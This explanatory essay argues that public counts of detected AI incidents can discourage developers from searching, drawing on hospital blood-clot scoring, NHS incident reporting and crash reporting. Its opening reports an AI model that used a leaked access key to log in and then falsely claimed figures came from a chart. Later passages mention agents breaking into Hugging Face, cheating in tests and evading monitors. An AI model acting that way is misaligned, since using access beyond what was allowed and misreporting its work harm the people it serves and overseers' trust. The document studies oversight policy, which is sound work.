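# How counting detected AI misbehavior against developers discourages them from looking for it

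## Why a count of detected incidents can reward not looking

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system acts outside its instructions or limits. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes a typical one from May 2026, in which an internal OpenAI model had to find earnings data for some counties. When ordinary retrieval failed, the model tried disposable email addresses, searched the code-hosting site GitHub for leaked access keys and logged in with one of them. It still got no data, and then output nine figures with a statement that it had copied them from the website's chart.

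Developers publish accounts of AI misbehavior, researchers collect them in databases, and laws in California and the European Union require developers to report the most serious incidents. An incident can be counted only if someone finds it, so the number on record depends on how hard people searched as well as on how often the system misbehaved. Most readers will still take a high number as a bad sign. If the public or a regulator judges a developer by that number, the developer can lower it either by building a better-behaved system or by searching less.

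### Why anyone counts small incidents

Regulators of dangerous technologies count small events because the large ones are too rare to measure. A nuclear plant may run for decades without damage to its reactor core just because it was lucky, so a record of zero accidents doesn't show that it is safe. In 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a program to study precursors, lesser events that could have ended in core damage if something else had also gone wrong. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* ranks them by conditional core damage probability, the chance of core damage given that the event has happened.

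Small events are also common. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused no harm. They also cite an estimate that there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event.

The same reasoning applies to AI. Many researchers worry most about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Nobody can safely let that happen to measure it, as *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) points out, so researchers look for precursor behavior in contained scenarios. But the inference from small events to large ones is weaker for AI than for nuclear power. NRC analysts can assign each event a probability of core damage, while *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) still lists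 it as an open research question which lesser AI deviations warn of something severe.

Another difference matters more for incentives. The NRC program's main purpose was to gauge the risk from all operating plants together, not from individual ones, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). An industry-wide total gives any one plant little reason to shorten its own list, but counts of AI incidents usually name the company, which gives it more reason to do so.

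### How developers look for incidents

Before releasing a system, developers red-team it, which means they try to make it misbehave to find its faults. A red-teamer might disguise a forbidden request as a harmless one, or give an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser) a job it can finish only by breaking a rule.

Both before and after release, a developer can also read transcripts, the stored records of what a system wrote and did during each run. A large developer has far more of them than its staff could read, so it uses automated monitoring, in which another AI model reads the activity and flags whatever looks wrong. OpenAI has described AI reviewers that look for misbehavior across millions of conversations. These reviewers miss some misbehavior. In an experiment in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR, a research organization that tests AI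 systems, had agents attempt an extra task alongside an ordinary one while a second model tried to spot the extra task. The second model's success rate depended on how capable it was relative to the agent.

The developer decides how much red-teaming, storage and monitoring to pay for, and together these make up its search effort.

### The arithmetic of a detected count

Two quantities link search effort to the count. Coverage is the share of all relevant activity that someone examined. Sensitivity is the chance that the examiner notices an incident, given that the activity containing it came under examination. Then:

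**expected detected count = true incidents × coverage × sensitivity**

Take two imaginary developers.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 100 | 40 |
| Coverage | 5% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Expected detected count | 3 | 24 |

B has fewer than half as many incidents as A, and its published list is eight times as long.

An outsider who knew each developer's coverage and sensitivity could correct the counts by dividing each one by the share of incidents that developer detects. This gives 3 ÷ 0.03 = 100 for A and 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40 for B. But A's estimate would still be poor. Each incident A finds stands for about 33, so finding one more or one fewer would move the estimate to 133 or 67. The same change at B would move its estimate by less than 2. Searching less therefore lowers the count and also makes it harder to correct.

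The formula assumes that the examined activity resembles the rest, but it often doesn't, because a sensible searcher looks first where incidents are likely. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely as others to contain violations of its published rules for model behavior. A developer that reads those conversations first will find more incidents at the same coverage than one that reads at random. Sensitivity is even harder to measure, because searchers don't know which incidents they missed. One way to estimate it is to plant known cases and count how many the monitor catches, which is in effect what METR's experiment did.

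Sensitivity can be low in practice. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of the cases it disclosed. They also report that when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, the company's first automated scan found only a quarter of the secrets that a better method later recovered, so the first scan's sensitivity was at most 0.25.

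METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. Of these, 24 come from public documents: 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany new models) and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Ranking companies by this list would put Anthropic at the bottom, but the numbers may show only that Anthropic publishes more detail. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

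Even if developers found every incident, the count could still mislead, because the number of incidents grows with use. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that a raw count combines: how readily people observe and report incidents, how much people use the systems, and how often harm occurs per use. One of its examples is American users who raise suicide or self-harm with a chatbot. A public incident database held 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, which suggests that chatbots became much worse at handling these conversations. Using partial public data, the paper estimates that harmful or inadequate responses rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million. On those figures, the share of bad responses fell from 60% to a third, which the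 raw count alone could not show. The estimate is rough, and the paper's uncertainty calculation gives a weight of only 59% to the interpretation that use rose while harm per use fell.

Turning a count into a rate requires a denominator, such as the number of runs, patients, miles or logs examined. Lemieux and Abouzeid found a denominator in only one report among the 2026 cases they studied. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 17 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in 43 test runs and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 35. Readers can compare these figures because the same institute ran both sets of tests and reported the number of runs in each.

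### When searching pays

So far the developer's search effort has been a given. Suppose now that the developer chooses it, and is deciding whether to pay for one more search. Let

- d be the chance that the search finds an incident,
- c be the cost of the search,
- B be the developer's gain from fixing the fault,
- F be the penalty if the developer finds the incident itself,
- G be the penalty if outsiders find it, and
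- q be the chance that outsiders do find it if the developer does not.

The penalties include fines, lost customers and bad press. If the incident stays unfound, the developer faces an expected penalty of qG. If the search turns it up, the developer gains B, pays F and no longer has qG hanging over it. Searching therefore pays when

**d(B + qG − F) > c**

If q = 0.1 and, in any unit of money, B = 3, G = 20 and F = 10, the bracket is 3 + 2 − 10 = −5. When the bracket is negative, the developer would not search even if searching were free. A better detector does not help, because a higher d only makes an unwelcome discovery more likely.

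Either of two changes reverses the result. If the penalty for self-found incidents drops from 10 to 2, the bracket becomes 3 + 2 − 2 = +3. If instead the chance of outside discovery rises from 0.1 to 0.5, it becomes 3 + 10 − 10 = +3. In both cases, the developer will search if the cost is less than 3d.

In this example, doubling both penalties, F and G, makes searching even less worthwhile (3 + 4 − 20 = −13), because the developer incurs F for certain once it finds the incident but incurs G only one time in ten. To make searching worthwhile by raising G alone, a regulator would have to raise it from 20 to more than 70.

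*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) presents a closely related economic model for pollution. It starts with the Coors Brewing Company, which reviewed its Colorado operations and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal ethanol emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines based on Coors' own disclosure, although it would never have known of the violations without the company's review. In the paper's model, a firm must investigate before it can fix anything, and investigating makes the regulator more likely to learn of the harm.

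An ordinary fine cannot give a firm the right incentives both to investigate and to repair. Suppose the harm is 10, and the chance of being caught is 0.5 if the firm has investigated and 0.2 if it hasn't. The regulator sets the fine at 20, so that a firm that has investigated faces an expected fine of 10, equal to the harm. A firm that hasn't investigated expects to pay only 4. If a repair would cost 6, society would gain 4 from it, but the firm would be spending 6 to avoid an expected fine of 4. If a repair would cost 12, it isn't worth making, and investigating only raises the firm's expected fine from 4 to 10. Both effects lead the firm to investigate too little. A negligence rule, which fines only firms that fail to make worthwhile repairs, removes the second effect but not the first.

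Both models assume that the developer or firm considers only what it stands to gain or lose, but real companies have other motives. Some of their engineers would search because they think it right. Employees may press managers to search, or leave if the managers refuse. A company may also see disclosure as partly a benefit because it values a reputation for candor with customers or regulators. In the example above, motives worth more than 5 to the developer would turn the bracket positive without any change in the rules. The models also omit some reasons not to search. For example, a company that knows of a fault and is slow to fix it may face worse legal trouble than one that never knew. The inequality gives the direction in which penalties push developers, but evidence is needed to determine how far developers actually move.

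### Three claims that need separate evidence

The argument rests on three claims, and evidence for one of them is often mistaken for evidence for another.

The formula implies that, in principle, counts depend on how much developers search, but how large the effect is remains an open question. Evidence comes from comparing counts made with different amounts of searching. Examples include the 2026 searches of AI agents' logs and studies of surveillance bias in hospitals, where hospitals that test more find more problems and so appear worse.

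One claim is that regulators, courts, customers and the press penalize developers for higher counts of detected incidents. The fines that Colorado sought from Coors are evidence for this.

*The party being measured searches less in response.* This is the hardest to establish, because it requires measuring search effort before and after the penalty, or comparing the party with similar ones that faced no penalty. Pfaff and Sanchirico quote lawyers and commentators who believed that firms audited themselves too rarely for fear of the results, and they prove that such fear would be rational, but they do not measure how much auditing it prevented. A developer could also face heavy penalties, know that searching inflates its count, and search anyway.

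### From occurrence to public record

A public list of incidents can be short for reasons other than a lack of searching. An incident can drop out at any of four stages before it enters a public count. People have to notice that something odd has happened (detection), work out that an AI system did it and which one (attribution), write the event down as an incident (recording), and tell a regulator or the public (disclosure).

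Incidents drop out of the count at every stage, often without any bad intent. Hugging Face announced its break-in on July 16, 2026 without knowing which model was responsible, and OpenAI made the connection four days later. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating but included only the 18 most interesting in its list. Disclosure is incomplete even where the law requires it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse vaccine reactions.

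Counts by outsiders also depend on what people notice and report. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looks for real-world cases of AI systems covertly pursuing their own goals in material that users post publicly. An observatory at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank where Shaffer Shane works, has recorded more than 1,600 loss-of-control incidents in 2026 from posts on X. A user has to notice an incident, see that it matters and post about it before the observatory can count it, and the observatory thinks its total is probably too low (Eastern Eye, 2026).

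Not looking is a failure at the first stage, detection. It can also happen at attribution, when staff see strange activity and nobody traces it to its source. The developer then doesn't know enough to fix the fault. If it has kept the transcripts, a later search can still find the incident. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Anthropic's first scan of its security tests missed one of four incidents, which a later review found.

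When recording and disclosing incidents, a developer can use a narrow definition to exclude events it knows about. Wei and Heim describe state laws that excused companies from reporting data breaches if the stolen data was encrypted. Companies then stayed silent even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. With AI, it is often genuinely unclear what should count. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* includes a statement from OpenAI that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misbehavior found in training, evaluation and use. The case involved agents that had left posts on a dormant wiki, and TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says it does not fit cleanly into any of the European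 reporting categories.

Hiding happens at the same two stages, but here the developer knows that the event counts and keeps it off the record or out of public view. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes this in cyber insurance, where companies bury the findings of forensic investigations to avoid creating evidence of their own negligence. Being able to hide findings can make a developer more willing to search, which the inequality alone doesn't show. A developer that expects to keep a finding quiet four times in five faces an expected F of 2 instead of 10, leaving aside any extra penalty for the cover-up. The bracket is then +3, so searching is worthwhile. Such a developer may search hard and fix what it finds while its public count stays low. If a new law then makes hiding impossible and leaves F at 10, the bracket returns to −5, and the developer does better by not searching.

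## Hospitals: those that test more for blood clots report more of them

US regulators have scored hospitals on their complications for years. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, also keeps billing records that list the scans each hospital performed and the complications its doctors diagnosed. Researchers can therefore compare how much hospitals look for complications with how many they find, across thousands of hospitals, which nobody can yet do for AI developers. Blood clots are the complication researchers have examined most closely in this way.

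### Clots that cause no symptoms

Venous thromboembolism is a blood clot that forms in a vein. In deep vein thrombosis, the clot forms in a deep vein, usually in the leg, where it can block blood flow and cause swelling and pain. If it breaks off and travels to the lungs, it becomes a pulmonary embolism, which can kill. Surgery and serious injuries make clots more likely, so hospitals try to prevent them with blood thinners such as heparin and devices that squeeze the legs. Doctors call these measures prophylaxis.

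Doctors look for leg clots with duplex ultrasound, which shows blood flow in the veins, and for lung clots mostly with chest CT scans. Many leg clots cause no symptoms. *Surveillance or no surveillance for deep venous thrombosis and outcomes* cites a study of injured patients who had weekly ultrasounds, in which doctors had not suspected 86% of the clots found. It also cites evidence that medical history and physical examination are poor ways to tell which intensive care patients have leg clots. A hospital that scans only patients with swollen or painful legs will miss many clots that routine scans would find.

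The scanning schedule can change the reported clot rate severalfold. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a research review, compares groups of patients by how their doctors looked for clots. Doctors who scanned only when they suspected a clot found one in 5.5% of patients. The rate was 15.1% in a group where every patient had an ultrasound on day 7, and 20.7% in a group scanned twice a week. The last two figures each come from a single group, so differences between the patients may explain part of the gap.

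### How clot rates came to affect payment

The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) maintains the official US measure of these clots, Patient Safety Indicator 12 (PSI-12). AHRQ's *Perioperative Pulmonary Embolism or Deep Vein Thrombosis Rate* (2015) defines PSI-12 as the number of surgical patients with a clot as a secondary diagnosis, meaning one other than the main reason for the stay, per 1,000 surgical discharges. The definition excludes clots that patients already had when they arrived.

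Software calculates the rate from the diagnosis codes on discharge records, so it misses clots that nobody looked for and clots that appear after the patient has gone home. Salous, Reyad and colleagues (2019) found in *A significant proportion of venous thromboembolism events in general surgical patients* that 40% of the clots they counted came after discharge.

AHRQ first intended PSI-12 as a screening tool to help hospitals spot where their own care needed attention, according to *Patient Safety Indicator-12 Rarely Identifies Problems with Quality of Care*. The National Quality Forum, which vets US health care measures, later endorsed it, on July 31, 2008, according to the forum's *Postoperative Pulmonary Embolism or Deep Vein Thrombosis Rate (PSI 12)*. The trade article *What do you do when evidence changes?* (2013) reports that Medicare collected the rates for Hospital Compare, its public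 website for comparing hospitals, and planned to let clot rates affect what it paid hospitals from January 2015. PSI-12 counts toward payment as one component of PSI-90, a composite of several safety indicators. One of the payment programs that have used PSI-90 can change a hospital's Medicare payments by up to 2%.

Medicare also announced that it would penalize hospitals more directly, by no longer paying for the treatment of clots that developed after certain orthopedic operations. It did this because it classed these clots as "never events", meaning complications that should never happen.

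### Haut and Pronovost's argument

In June 2011 Elliott Haut, a surgeon, and Peter Pronovost, a critical care specialist, both at Johns Hopkins, published a commentary on surveillance bias in the medical journal *JAMA*. HealthExec's *JAMA commentary* quotes their short definition, "the more you look, the more you find."

Doctors disagree about whether to use ultrasound to screen injured patients who have no symptoms. Some do so because these patients are at high risk of clots, while others consider it unnecessary and too expensive. Both groups can defend their choice, but those who screen will report more clots. Because the official measures did not specify how thoroughly hospitals should look for clots, hospitals with equally good care could get very different scores.

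Under Medicare's rule for orthopedic patients, a hospital loses the payment for treating a clot if it finds one, but gets paid as usual if it doesn't look. Haut called this a "perverse incentive" (Johns Hopkins Medicine, *Rating Hospital Quality Means Asking the Right Questions, Experts Say*, 2011). In the previous section's inequality, the lost payment is part of F, the penalty for finding the problem oneself. Haut and Pronovost also warned in their commentary that rewards for better outcomes might lead doctors to skip appropriate tests to keep their reported complications low (Clark, in *Pronovost*, 2011).

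Haut also gave an example from his own hospital, Johns Hopkins, which gives most high-risk trauma patients regular ultrasounds before any symptoms appear. Maryland regulators noticed that the hospital had the highest rate of deep vein thrombosis in the state and asked why. Haut recalled the question as, in essence, "why are you doing such a bad job?" Hospital officials investigated and concluded that surveillance bias was the likely reason. But a hospital with a bad score has an interest in reaching that conclusion, and one hospital's experience can't rule out that its patients really had more clots. The episode is better evidence that regulators treat a high count as a bad sign than that they were wrong to do so in this case.

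The commentary proposed three remedies. Measures should specify which patients to test, with which method and how often. Policymakers should weigh the cost of each measure against its benefits before requiring it. Where standardized testing would be too expensive or risky, reviewers could check what share of the patients who got clots had received the right preventive care. A clot would then count differently depending on whether the hospital had given the patient every recommended treatment.

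### What nearly a million operations showed

Two years later, a group that included Haut tested the idea on national data. *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) used Medicare claims from 2009 and 2010 for 954,926 surgical discharges at 2,786 hospitals, all following one of 11 major operations. The researchers counted both scans and clots from the claims and adjusted the clot rates for differences in the patients' risk. They used public data on 2,838 hospitals for information on preventive care and on the hospitals themselves.

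They looked for three patterns that would suggest surveillance bias was distorting the measure, and found all three. Hospitals that followed the prevention guidelines more closely did not have fewer clots. Hospitals with more of the usual marks of quality did better on prevention but worse on clots. Hospitals that scanned more reported more clots.

| Hospitals ranked by | What the researchers measured | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
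|---|---|---|---|
| Use of imaging | Scans for clots per 1,000 patients | 32 | 167 |
| Use of imaging | Clots per 1,000 patients, adjusted for risk | 5.0 | 13.5 |
| Marks of quality | Adherence to prevention guidelines | 93.3% | 95.5% |
| Marks of quality | Clots per 1,000 patients, adjusted for risk | 4.8 | 6.4 |

Reported clot rates differed most when hospitals were grouped by how much imaging they did. Hospitals in the highest quarter did about five times as many scans as those in the lowest and reported 2.7 times as many clots. The reported rate rose with each quarter.

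By simple division, the quarter of hospitals that scanned least reported about one clot for every 6 scans, and the quarter that scanned most reported about one for every 12. The top quarter did 135 more scans per 1,000 patients than the bottom quarter and reported 8.5 more clots, or roughly one for every 16 extra scans. One would expect this pattern if hospitals scan the most worrying patients first and those that scan more go on to patients with weaker signs or none. If the hospitals that scanned most had instead had more patients with obvious clots, their scans should have found clots about as often as other hospitals' scans did.

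Hospitals that followed the prevention guidelines more closely had slightly higher clot rates, but adherence accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Most hospitals already scored above 90% on adherence, which left little room for a difference to appear. Bilimoria called the existing measures of prevention inadequate because they covered only the 24 hours around surgery. The result therefore doesn't suggest that blood thinners fail to prevent clots, but it does mean that patients could not use a hospital's clot rate to tell how well it followed the guidelines.

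The researchers also measured quality crudely, scoring hospitals on their size and their number of accreditations and quality programs. Large hospitals with many accreditations may attract sicker patients, and an adjustment based on billing records may not fully account for this.

### Checking the result against medical records

Billing records are a weak source of data on clots. *CDC Grand Rounds*, a review by the US public health agency, warns that diagnosis codes often don't correctly identify which patients have a new clot. If hospitals that scan more also record diagnoses more thoroughly on their bills, that alone could make them appear to have more clots.

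A later study dealt with this by taking its clot data from a surgical quality registry, which collects data from clinical records. It covered 208 hospitals in 2009 and 2010 and again ranked them by how much imaging they did. After adjustment for risk, 1.13% of patients in the lowest quarter of hospitals had a clot within 30 days of surgery, compared with 1.92% in the highest quarter. The trend remained when the researchers counted only clots found during the hospital stay. The imaging rate was the main influence on a hospital's clot rate, and no other hospital characteristic had a significant effect.

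Surveillance bias still appeared in the better data, but the gap was smaller. The highest quarter of hospitals had 1.7 times the clot rate of the lowest, compared with 2.7 times in the claims data. The two studies covered different sets of hospitals, so the difference doesn't show exactly how much billing records exaggerate the effect.

Neither study assigned hospitals at random to scan more or less, so the cause could run the other way. A hospital whose patients actually get more clots has more reason to scan. *Evaluation of hospital factors associated with hospital postoperative venous thromboembolism imaging utilisation* (Chung, Ju and colleagues, 2014) offers evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. It found that much of the difference in scanning after surgery had little to do with patients' medical condition. Teaching status, the number of trainee doctors per bed, the local malpractice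 climate and the local health care market all contributed.

Research on the US government's Veterans Affairs hospitals gives a more mixed result. *Association Between Inpatient Surveillance and Venous Thromboembolism Rates After Hospital Discharge* (2015) followed 25,975 patients who had surgery at 79 hospitals between 2005 and 2009. Of these, 296 had a clot during their stay, and another 114 had one after discharge but within 30 days of surgery. Hospitals that tested more during the stay tended to find more clots then (a correlation of 0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

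How much a hospital tested had almost no correlation (0.03) with how many clots its patients had after going home. If early detection protects patients, hospitals that test more should see fewer of these clots, but there were only 114 across 79 hospitals, so a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

The same study found that hospitals with more clots during the stay tended to have more clots after discharge, although the result was only just statistically significant. Surveillance bias can't easily explain this, because hospitals that tested more during the stay did not tend to test more afterward. Some hospitals probably do have more clots, and their doctors may test more because they see more. The clot rate therefore seems to reflect both real differences between hospitals and differences in testing, and a reader who has only the rate can't separate the two.

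### When finding more clots does not help

The main objection to praising hospitals that scan more is that some of the extra clots they find would never have caused trouble. Doctors call this overdiagnosis. A patient with a harmless clot gains nothing from the diagnosis but may still be treated. Blood thinners can cause dangerous bleeding. The alternative, a filter that surgeons place in the body's largest vein to catch clots on their way to the lungs, can also cause harm. *Data may mislead on quality* (Swannell, 2013) reported that Bilimoria and his colleagues raised the possibility of overdiagnosis at the hospitals in their study that used imaging heavily.

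The review of patients with brain injuries gives the objection some support. It cites earlier research in which routine ultrasound consistently found more leg clots but did not reduce the number of lung clots. If the extra leg clots would have become lung clots, treating them should have prevented some. But the review also cites an analysis of more than 200,000 patients in which a leg clot was the strongest predictor of a lung clot, raising the odds almost tenfold. Leg clots as a group are clearly dangerous, but it is uncertain how dangerous the ones are that only a routine scan would find.

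Doctors rarely leave a clot untreated once they have found it. *Prevalence of and Eligibility for Surveillance Without Anticoagulation Among Adults* studied patients with small clots in the outer branches of the lung arteries. Guidelines allow doctors to monitor some of these clots without giving blood thinners. Among 229 lower-risk patients, 35 met a version of the guideline criteria for monitoring. Only 6 of the 229 went home without blood thinners, and just one of those 6 had the recommended follow-up scans.

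In the inequality from the previous section, B is the gain from fixing what a search finds. For a harmless clot, B can be negative, and then the search was a mistake even if nobody penalizes the hospital. So a hospital that scans less because of PSI-12 might be neglecting its patients or sparing them needless treatment, and we can't tell which from scan counts alone.

Even if some clots are overdiagnosed, the clot rate is still a poor measure of quality. A high rate could mean poor prevention, careful searching or excessive searching, and a low rate could mean good prevention or too few scans. Overdiagnosis is also a weaker objection for AI than for medicine. It can lead to patients taking blood thinners they don't need, whereas a developer who reads the stored transcript of an AI agent's run may waste effort on harmless oddities.

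### What became of PSI-12

After the 2013 study, a spokesperson for the National Quality Forum said the clot measure, PSI-12, seemed to fit the criteria for a special review, which anyone could request if new evidence cast doubt on a measure. PSI-12 still exists, but AHRQ has narrowed it.

In 2008 the measure's name referred to "postoperative" clots. By March 2015 the word had changed to "perioperative", which covers the whole period around an operation, and the measure still counted clots in any deep vein. AHRQ's *PSI 12 Perioperative Pulmonary Embolism or Deep Vein Thrombosis Rate* (2021) counts leg clots only if they are proximal, meaning in the larger veins from the knee upward. It also excludes patients who arrived with an acute brain or spinal injury and patients on a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs.

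AHRQ's August 2025 edition of the same document adds exclusions for patients whose first operation took place on or after the tenth day of their stay and for patients with a clotting disorder that heparin can cause. Its list of codes for lung clots includes cases with multiple small clots in the outer branches but leaves out cases with only one.

These changes exclude some of the clots whose detection depends most on searching. A clot confined to the calf and found by routine ultrasound no longer counts against a hospital if staff record its location. If they don't, the clot may still count, because the list includes codes for clots in unspecified deep leg veins. The changes also leave out patients with brain injuries, whose clot rate, the review found, depends heavily on the scanning schedule.

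The revisions don't remove the bias, because the 2025 numerator, denominator and exclusions don't account for how many scans a hospital performed. Two hospitals with the same patients and the same care can still get different rates. Leg clots also don't make up most of the events at every hospital. In a review of 154 PSI-12 events at one hospital between 2015 and 2017, only 24% were leg clots alone, and the rest involved a clot in the lungs. Narrowing the definition of a leg clot could therefore have changed at most a quarter of that hospital's count.

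Medicare's Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program, which has used PSI-90 as one of its measures, will also continue in the 2027 fiscal year. Hospitals with the worst results can lose 1% of their Medicare payments, according to a notice from the Virginia Department of Health (2026). McDermott+'s *CMS releases FY 2027 IPPS final rule* reports that Medicare added no new measures to the program for that year.

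### Whether scoring led hospitals to test less

The clot studies show that hospitals which search more report more, but not that hospitals search less because regulators score them. Bilimoria and his colleagues compared hospitals with one another in 2009 and 2010, years before PSI-12 was due to affect payment. To show that scoring discourages searching, researchers would have to follow scanning over time and find that it fell when the penalties began.

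There is little evidence on whether hospitals respond by testing less, and much of it consists of warnings. Bilimoria and his colleagues worried that hospitals might order fewer scans, or give blood thinners to patients who didn't need them. Ric Day, an Australian professor of clinical pharmacology, feared that hospitals would learn that if they don't look for clots they won't find them. Both concerns are plausible, but neither is backed by a count of scans that hospitals chose not to do.

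The discussion of hospital infections has a similar gap. Health authorities and magazines rank hospitals by infection rates, which depend partly on how carefully staff look for infections. In *Public Reporting of Health Care–Associated Surveillance Data*, Talbot, Bratzler and colleagues write for a US advisory committee on infection control that many features of infection surveillance limit the value of comparing hospitals. Lin, Hota and colleagues write in *Quality of traditional surveillance for public reporting of nosocomial bloodstream infection rates* that a fair comparison requires all hospitals to carry out surveillance in the same way. In a 2011 blog post, *Surveillance bias and public reporting*, infection specialists complained that published rankings reward hospitals that manipulate their rates or search badly for infections. They offered no data on how many hospitals do either.

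Some indirect evidence suggests that financial pressure could plausibly affect how much hospitals scan. Chung and colleagues found that the malpractice climate influences scanning, so doctors' testing habits do react to legal pressure. Hospitals also care about the score itself. *Multimodal quality improvement project on reducing hospital perioperative thromboembolic events* (Peseski, Vail and colleagues, 2025), which has PSI-12 in its title, describes a four-part program at one institution to reduce its rate of clots after surgery. Such a program may well prevent clots, but confirming that from a falling PSI-12 rate would require knowing whether the number of scans had fallen too.

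Medicare's records include the scans, so a better test is possible. Researchers could compare scanning before and after January 2015 at hospitals that Medicare's payment programs cover and at Veterans Affairs hospitals, which Medicare does not pay in this way. If scanning fell only at the hospitals in Medicare's programs, and fell most for patients without symptoms, that would be strong evidence of a response to scoring. Lung clots and deaths in the months after discharge would then help show whether the drop in scanning had affected patients' health.

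In the 2009–2010 data, some hospitals scanned five times as much as others, even though a high clot rate was already drawing unwelcome attention from regulators, as it had at Johns Hopkins. Any pressure hospitals felt at that time was therefore not strong enough to end heavy scanning.

### England, where a high count was a good sign

English health officials took the opposite view of high numbers. In 2003 the National Health Service (NHS) set up the National Reporting and Learning System, a database where staff could report any event that harmed a patient or could have done so. According to *Organisational reporting and learning systems*, this followed an official report which argued that the NHS had to replace its culture of blame with an open and fair one, because staff who fear punishment don't report errors.

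Unlike the clot rates, the English counts reflect recording more than detection. A clot without symptoms stays unknown until someone scans for it, but a nurse who realizes they gave the wrong dose already knows about the incident and only has to decide whether to write it down.

Consistently high reporting "tend[s] to be a mark of high reliability organisations", according to the National Reporting and Learning System's *Quarterly Data Summary* (2009). In the first three months of 2009 the system received 250,059 incident reports from England, while 22 NHS organizations, 6% of the total, sent none. In March the agency in charge of the system began to publish figures for each organization, hoping to encourage more and better reporting. Days later the Healthcare Commission, then the NHS watchdog, criticized many hospital organizations for reporting too little, according to Digital Health's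 *Report shows flaws in safety reporting* (2009).

Research partly supported this reading. Hutchinson, Young and colleagues (2009), in *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data*, analyzed 18 months of incident reports from all acute hospitals in England. Hospitals with higher reporting rates had better results on safety culture in the annual NHS staff survey and better risk management ratings from the NHS Litigation Authority, which handled negligence claims. A smaller share of their reports concerned slips, trips and falls, which suggests that their staff also reported kinds of incident that went unreported at other hospitals.

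But the researchers found no apparent link between reporting and death rates, even after allowing for the number of deaths expected among each hospital's patients. Part of the link between reporting and culture may also come from how culture was measured, since the staff survey asks about incident reporting. A hospital whose staff say they report incidents will tend to have more reports.

Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) returned to the question in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, using almost 5.9 million reports from 148 hospital organizations over ten years. The number of reports rose from 66,931 for 2003 to 2005 combined to more than a million a year by 2013. English hospitals can't have become that much more dangerous, so nearly all of the growth must have come from more reporting.

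For 2011 the researchers compared each organization's reports per 100 admissions with other signs of safety. The correlation with its death rate was −0.01, and with patients' ratings of their care it was 0.09. Neither differed significantly from zero. By these measures, organizations that reported more were neither safer nor more dangerous than those that reported less. The researchers acknowledge that death rates are a poor guide to safety, because only some hospital deaths are avoidable. So the reporting rate may be related to safety in ways that this comparison could not detect.

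Organizations had higher reporting rates when more of their staff said in the staff survey that they had reported an incident in the past month (a correlation of 0.18). The share of staff who said they had seen an incident was not significantly correlated with reporting rates (0.09). The official count was therefore more closely related to whether staff reported incidents than to whether they saw them.

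Reporting was also higher where staff said their employer encouraged it (0.26), gave feedback on changes made as a result (0.20) and kept reports confidential (0.17). It was lower where staff said their employer punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). This comes closer than anything in the clot studies to showing that penalties suppress counts, but the correlation is small, and a survey at one point in time can't show which came first. The correlation also concerns the punishment of individual staff and their willingness to report, so it doesn't show that a hospital threatened with a fine would search less.

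In the paper's tables, the relationship between legal claims per bed and overall reporting is not statistically significant (p = 0.12 in the simple comparison and 0.49 after adjustment for other factors). The paper nevertheless states that hospitals which reported more had fewer legal claims, and suggests that a stronger safety culture may be the reason.

Howell and colleagues also cite an earlier review of patients' case notes, which found that the reporting system identified only about 5% of the errors that harmed patients. A hospital that recorded 5% of such errors could double its count by recording 10%, or halve it by recording 2.5%, with no change in what happened to its patients.

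Treating a high count as a good sign removed one reason not to report incidents, but it did not make the count a measure of safety. It could also distort the count, since a hospital that wants to look conscientious can file more reports about trivial events. Howell and colleagues concluded that nobody should use reporting rates to judge a hospital's safety. They suggested that the written descriptions in the reports were more useful than the totals, because they could help explain why incidents happen. The NHS has since replaced the database with a service called Learn from patient safety events, as *Patient safety in prisons* notes.

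## Self-driving cars: crash reports and counts of human takeovers

A hospital decides whether to look for a blood clot in each patient, but a carmaker largely decides how it will look for crashes once, when it chooses what its cars will record and send back. That choice affects how many crashes it learns about for as long as the cars are on the road.

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving under its Standing General Order. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) collected reports of disengagements, in which a car's automated driving switches off or a human test driver takes over. In April 2026, the DMV adopted rules that replace those reports with other measures.

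### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* distinguishes two kinds of system. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road. Carmakers have installed it in millions of vehicles, most of them privately owned. An automated driving system (ADS), such as a robotaxi's, does all the driving under set conditions.

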